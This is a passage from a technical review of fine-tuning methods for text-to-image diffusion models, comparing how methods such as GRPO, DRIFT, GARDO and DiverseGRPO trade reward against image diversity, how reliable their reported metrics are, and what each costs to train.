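| GARDO | 61%, 0.62 | 66%, 0.65 | 69%, 0.85 | 63%, 0.82 |
| DiverseGRPO | 60%, 0.65 | 65%, 0.65 | 68%, 0.86 | 63%, 0.83 |
| DRIFT | 76%, 0.92 | 77%, 0.93 | 73%, 0.91 | 69%, 0.90 |

The three methods that reward variety beat plain GRPO on both measures in every column, so slower learning cannot explain their extra diversity. GARDO and DiverseGRPO are nearly tied.

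The KL penalty and Nabla-GFlowNet are harder to judge. In the first column, both kept more diversity than plain GRPO (56% against 51%) but gained less reward. The KL run made 87% of GRPO's gain. If GRPO's diversity fell in a straight line as its reward rose, an earlier GRPO checkpoint with that gain would have kept 57%, slightly more than the KL run. The same calculation for Nabla-GFlowNet gives 56%, the same as it actually kept. If GRPO's images improved before they began to look alike, as in the runs of Clark and colleagues, its early checkpoints would have kept even more diversity. Neither method therefore has a clear advantage over early stopping in this column. The KL penalty looks better in the other three columns, where it raised both diversity and reward.

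The table's Vendi scores rank the methods differently:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| GRPO with KL | 43.7 | 44.1 | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 44.2 | 45.9 | 38.9 | 34.6 |
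| GARDO | 42.1 | 45.2 | 43.1 | 31.7 |
| DiverseGRPO | 41.4 | 48.7 | 42.6 | 31.5 |
| DRIFT | 44.9 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 39.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2, DiverseGRPO has the highest Vendi score of the tuned models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, GARDO and DiverseGRPO have lower Vendi scores than plain GRPO, although both kept more DreamSim diversity.

These Vendi scores must have been computed on images pooled from different prompts, because 40 images can score at most 40 and the base models score above 70. The scores therefore can't describe the variety within a single prompt. A model that made only one distinct picture for each of 40 unrelated prompts could still score as high as 40. The pooled score also falls when images for different prompts share a style. That may have lowered the scores of GARDO and DiverseGRPO with HPSv2, since their bonuses compare only images made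 from the same prompt.

The measures also give conflicting results for CADS, which adds noise to the prompt only during generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its DreamSim diversity was 4% above the base model's, but its recall was only 0.66, meaning its images covered about two-thirds of the base model's. Its reward was slightly below the base model's.

### How far to trust the ranking

Liu and colleagues developed DRIFT, the winning method, which trains on DreamSim distances. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT kept 53% of the base model's CLIP diversity and GRPO kept 41%, a gap about half as large as the one on DreamSim diversity. DRIFT still ranks first among the tuned models on CLIP diversity in all four settings.

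DRIFT's two figures in each cell may also come from different checkpoints, since the paper matches models on either reward or diversity. If the main table follows this rule, DRIFT kept 76% of the diversity when its reward was close to a baseline's, and reached a reward of 0.92 when its diversity was close to a baseline's. DRIFT would still have the better trade-off, but a single model may not have achieved both results.

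Plain GRPO's rewards are suspiciously low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, its reward rose only half as much as DRIFT's, even though GRPO trains on the reward alone and DRIFT also optimizes a diversity bonus. With enough training and good settings, GRPO should eventually catch up. DRIFT's changes may make training more efficient, or the GRPO run may have been too short or poorly tuned. The table includes the KL penalty at only one strength, β = 0.001, so it shows only one point on that method's trade-off between reward and variety. The paper lists a single random seed for training, so its error bars may not include differences between training runs.

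A second evaluation used 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DRIFT again had the highest DreamSim diversity and reward of the tuned models in all four settings, but several baselines did much better than before. These are the rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore:

| Method | Reward, 40 prompts | Reward, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.30 |
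| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GRPO with KL | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The new prompts alone are unlikely to explain such large increases, because the results for the base model and DRIFT barely changed. The second evaluation may have used different checkpoints. DRIFT's lead in reward over the best baseline shrank from 0.27 to 0.05, but its lead in diversity persisted, at 83% against 68% for DiverseGRPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, DRIFT's diversity lead was small, at 71% against 69% for GARDO.

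In the second evaluation, GARDO and DiverseGRPO no longer fell below plain GRPO on the Vendi score, so their lower scores in the first are probably not a stable property of the methods. The second evaluation also measured FID from the base model's images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward, the KL-penalised model stayed closer to the base than DRIFT did, with an FID of 18.1 against DRIFT's 22.1. DRIFT's images were more varied, but some of that variety was a kind the base model doesn't produce.

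### Comparisons by other groups

In the FLUX.1-dev experiments by Ma and colleagues, GARDO kept more variety than Flow-GRPO on two of the three rewards. But with PickScore it had lower reward and slightly less variety, the opposite of what the DRIFT table shows for GARDO and GRPO. The two comparisons used different generators, diversity measures and settings, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

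Their results also help show how GFlowNets compare with Flow-GRPO, which McAllister and colleagues had described as unknown. DAG-DB earned less reward than Flow-GRPO on all three tasks but produced more variety than the base model. Stopping Flow-GRPO early would probably not have matched that variety. DAG-DB thus offers a different trade-off between reward and variety on FLUX, while Nabla-GFlowNet's results in the DRIFT table mostly resemble those of GRPO with a KL penalty.

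Nabla-GFlowNet's settings may have hurt its results. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee and colleagues reran several methods that use the reward's gradient, with prompts that tested object counts and positions as well as appearance. Performance dropped sharply with the original designs because they give little weight to the early denoising steps, where a model has to learn counts and positions. Earlier tests had used mostly aesthetic rewards, which hid the problem. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that combine objects and scenes, so a similar mismatch could have lowered Nabla-GFlowNet's reward there.

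A fairer test of the KL penalty comes from Passaro and colleagues, who tried several strengths on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared models at equal reward. Their distribution-based reward, called distributional functional rewards (DFR), supplements a penalty on changes in velocity. In one version, the bonus for an image x is in effect

(average distance from x to the tuned model's images) − (average distance from x to the base model's images)

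Suppose day and night scenes are at distance 1 from each other, and the base model makes them equally often, but the tuned model makes 90% day scenes. A night scene then gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a day scene gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A bizarre image at distance 1 from everything gets about 1 − 1 = 0, whereas an ordinary diversity bonus would be largest for that image. This version measures distance directly between compressed images, so it needs no separate feature network.

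On GenEval, it scored 0.95 with 9% more diversity than a KL-penalised run. A version that rewards DreamSim diversity scored 0.96 on text rendering with 17% more diversity. In the main DRIFT table, DRIFT's images on the same generator were 17% more diverse than those of GRPO with KL for PickScore, and 11% more diverse for HPSv2. The two methods' advantages are similar in size, though the rewards differ and each group was testing its own method. DRIFT's advantage over GRPO with KL was much larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, at 37%.

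### What the methods cost to use

The methods also differ in how much training, memory and sampling they need. The table covers the case where a developer tries several regularization strengths before choosing one. "Base model" means that a second network must be kept in memory, which is unnecessary with LoRA.

| Method | Training runs | Extra models in training | Images per prompt in training | Strength adjustable after training |
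|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | One | None | No change | Yes, among saved checkpoints |
| LoRA scaling | One | None | No change | Yes |
| Annealed importance guidance | One | None, but generation uses both models | No change | Yes |
| KL penalty | One per strength | Base model | No change | No |
| Diffusion loss on stored images (DDRL) | One per strength | None | No change, plus the stored images | No |
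| Nabla-GFlowNet | One per strength | Base model and a small correction network | No group needed | No |
| GARDO | One per setting | Two reward models, DINOv3 and a recent copy of the model | One group | No |
| DiverseGRPO | One per strength | Base model and DreamSim | One group | No |
| DFR without a feature network | One per strength | Base model | One group, plus base-model images | No |
| DRIFT | One per strength | DreamSim | Two groups' worth, 16 or 48 | No |

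Repeated training runs often use the most compute, as in Jena and colleagues' sweep of eight KL strengths. Testing another LoRA scale or checkpoint only requires generating a few images.

Extra networks and samples add less training time. Doubling the number of samples adds 28% to DRIFT's training time, almost all of it from generating the extra images and computing their DreamSim features. The reward model scores only the selected half of the images, so scoring time doesn't double, even with a slow reward model. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on two RTX 4090 graphics cards, which suggests that DreamSim's memory use is manageable. The two versions of DFR described above took only 7% and 1% more training time than the KL-penalised runs they were compared with.

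The underlying training algorithm can affect training time far more than any of these additions. Passaro and colleagues built DFR on RAM, a faster algorithm than GRPO, and trained 36 to 41 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. At that speed, eight complete runs take less than a quarter as long as one Flow-GRPO run, so it becomes practical to test a range of penalty strengths. A faster algorithm also passes through the useful checkpoints sooner, so the developer has to save and test them more often.

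A "No" in the last column applies only to the method's own setting. DRIFT, for example, trains LoRA weights, which a developer could still scale down after training. It is uncertain how well this works for a model trained with a diversity bonus, because Clark et al. and Jena et al. tested LoRA scaling on models trained on the reward's gradient alone.
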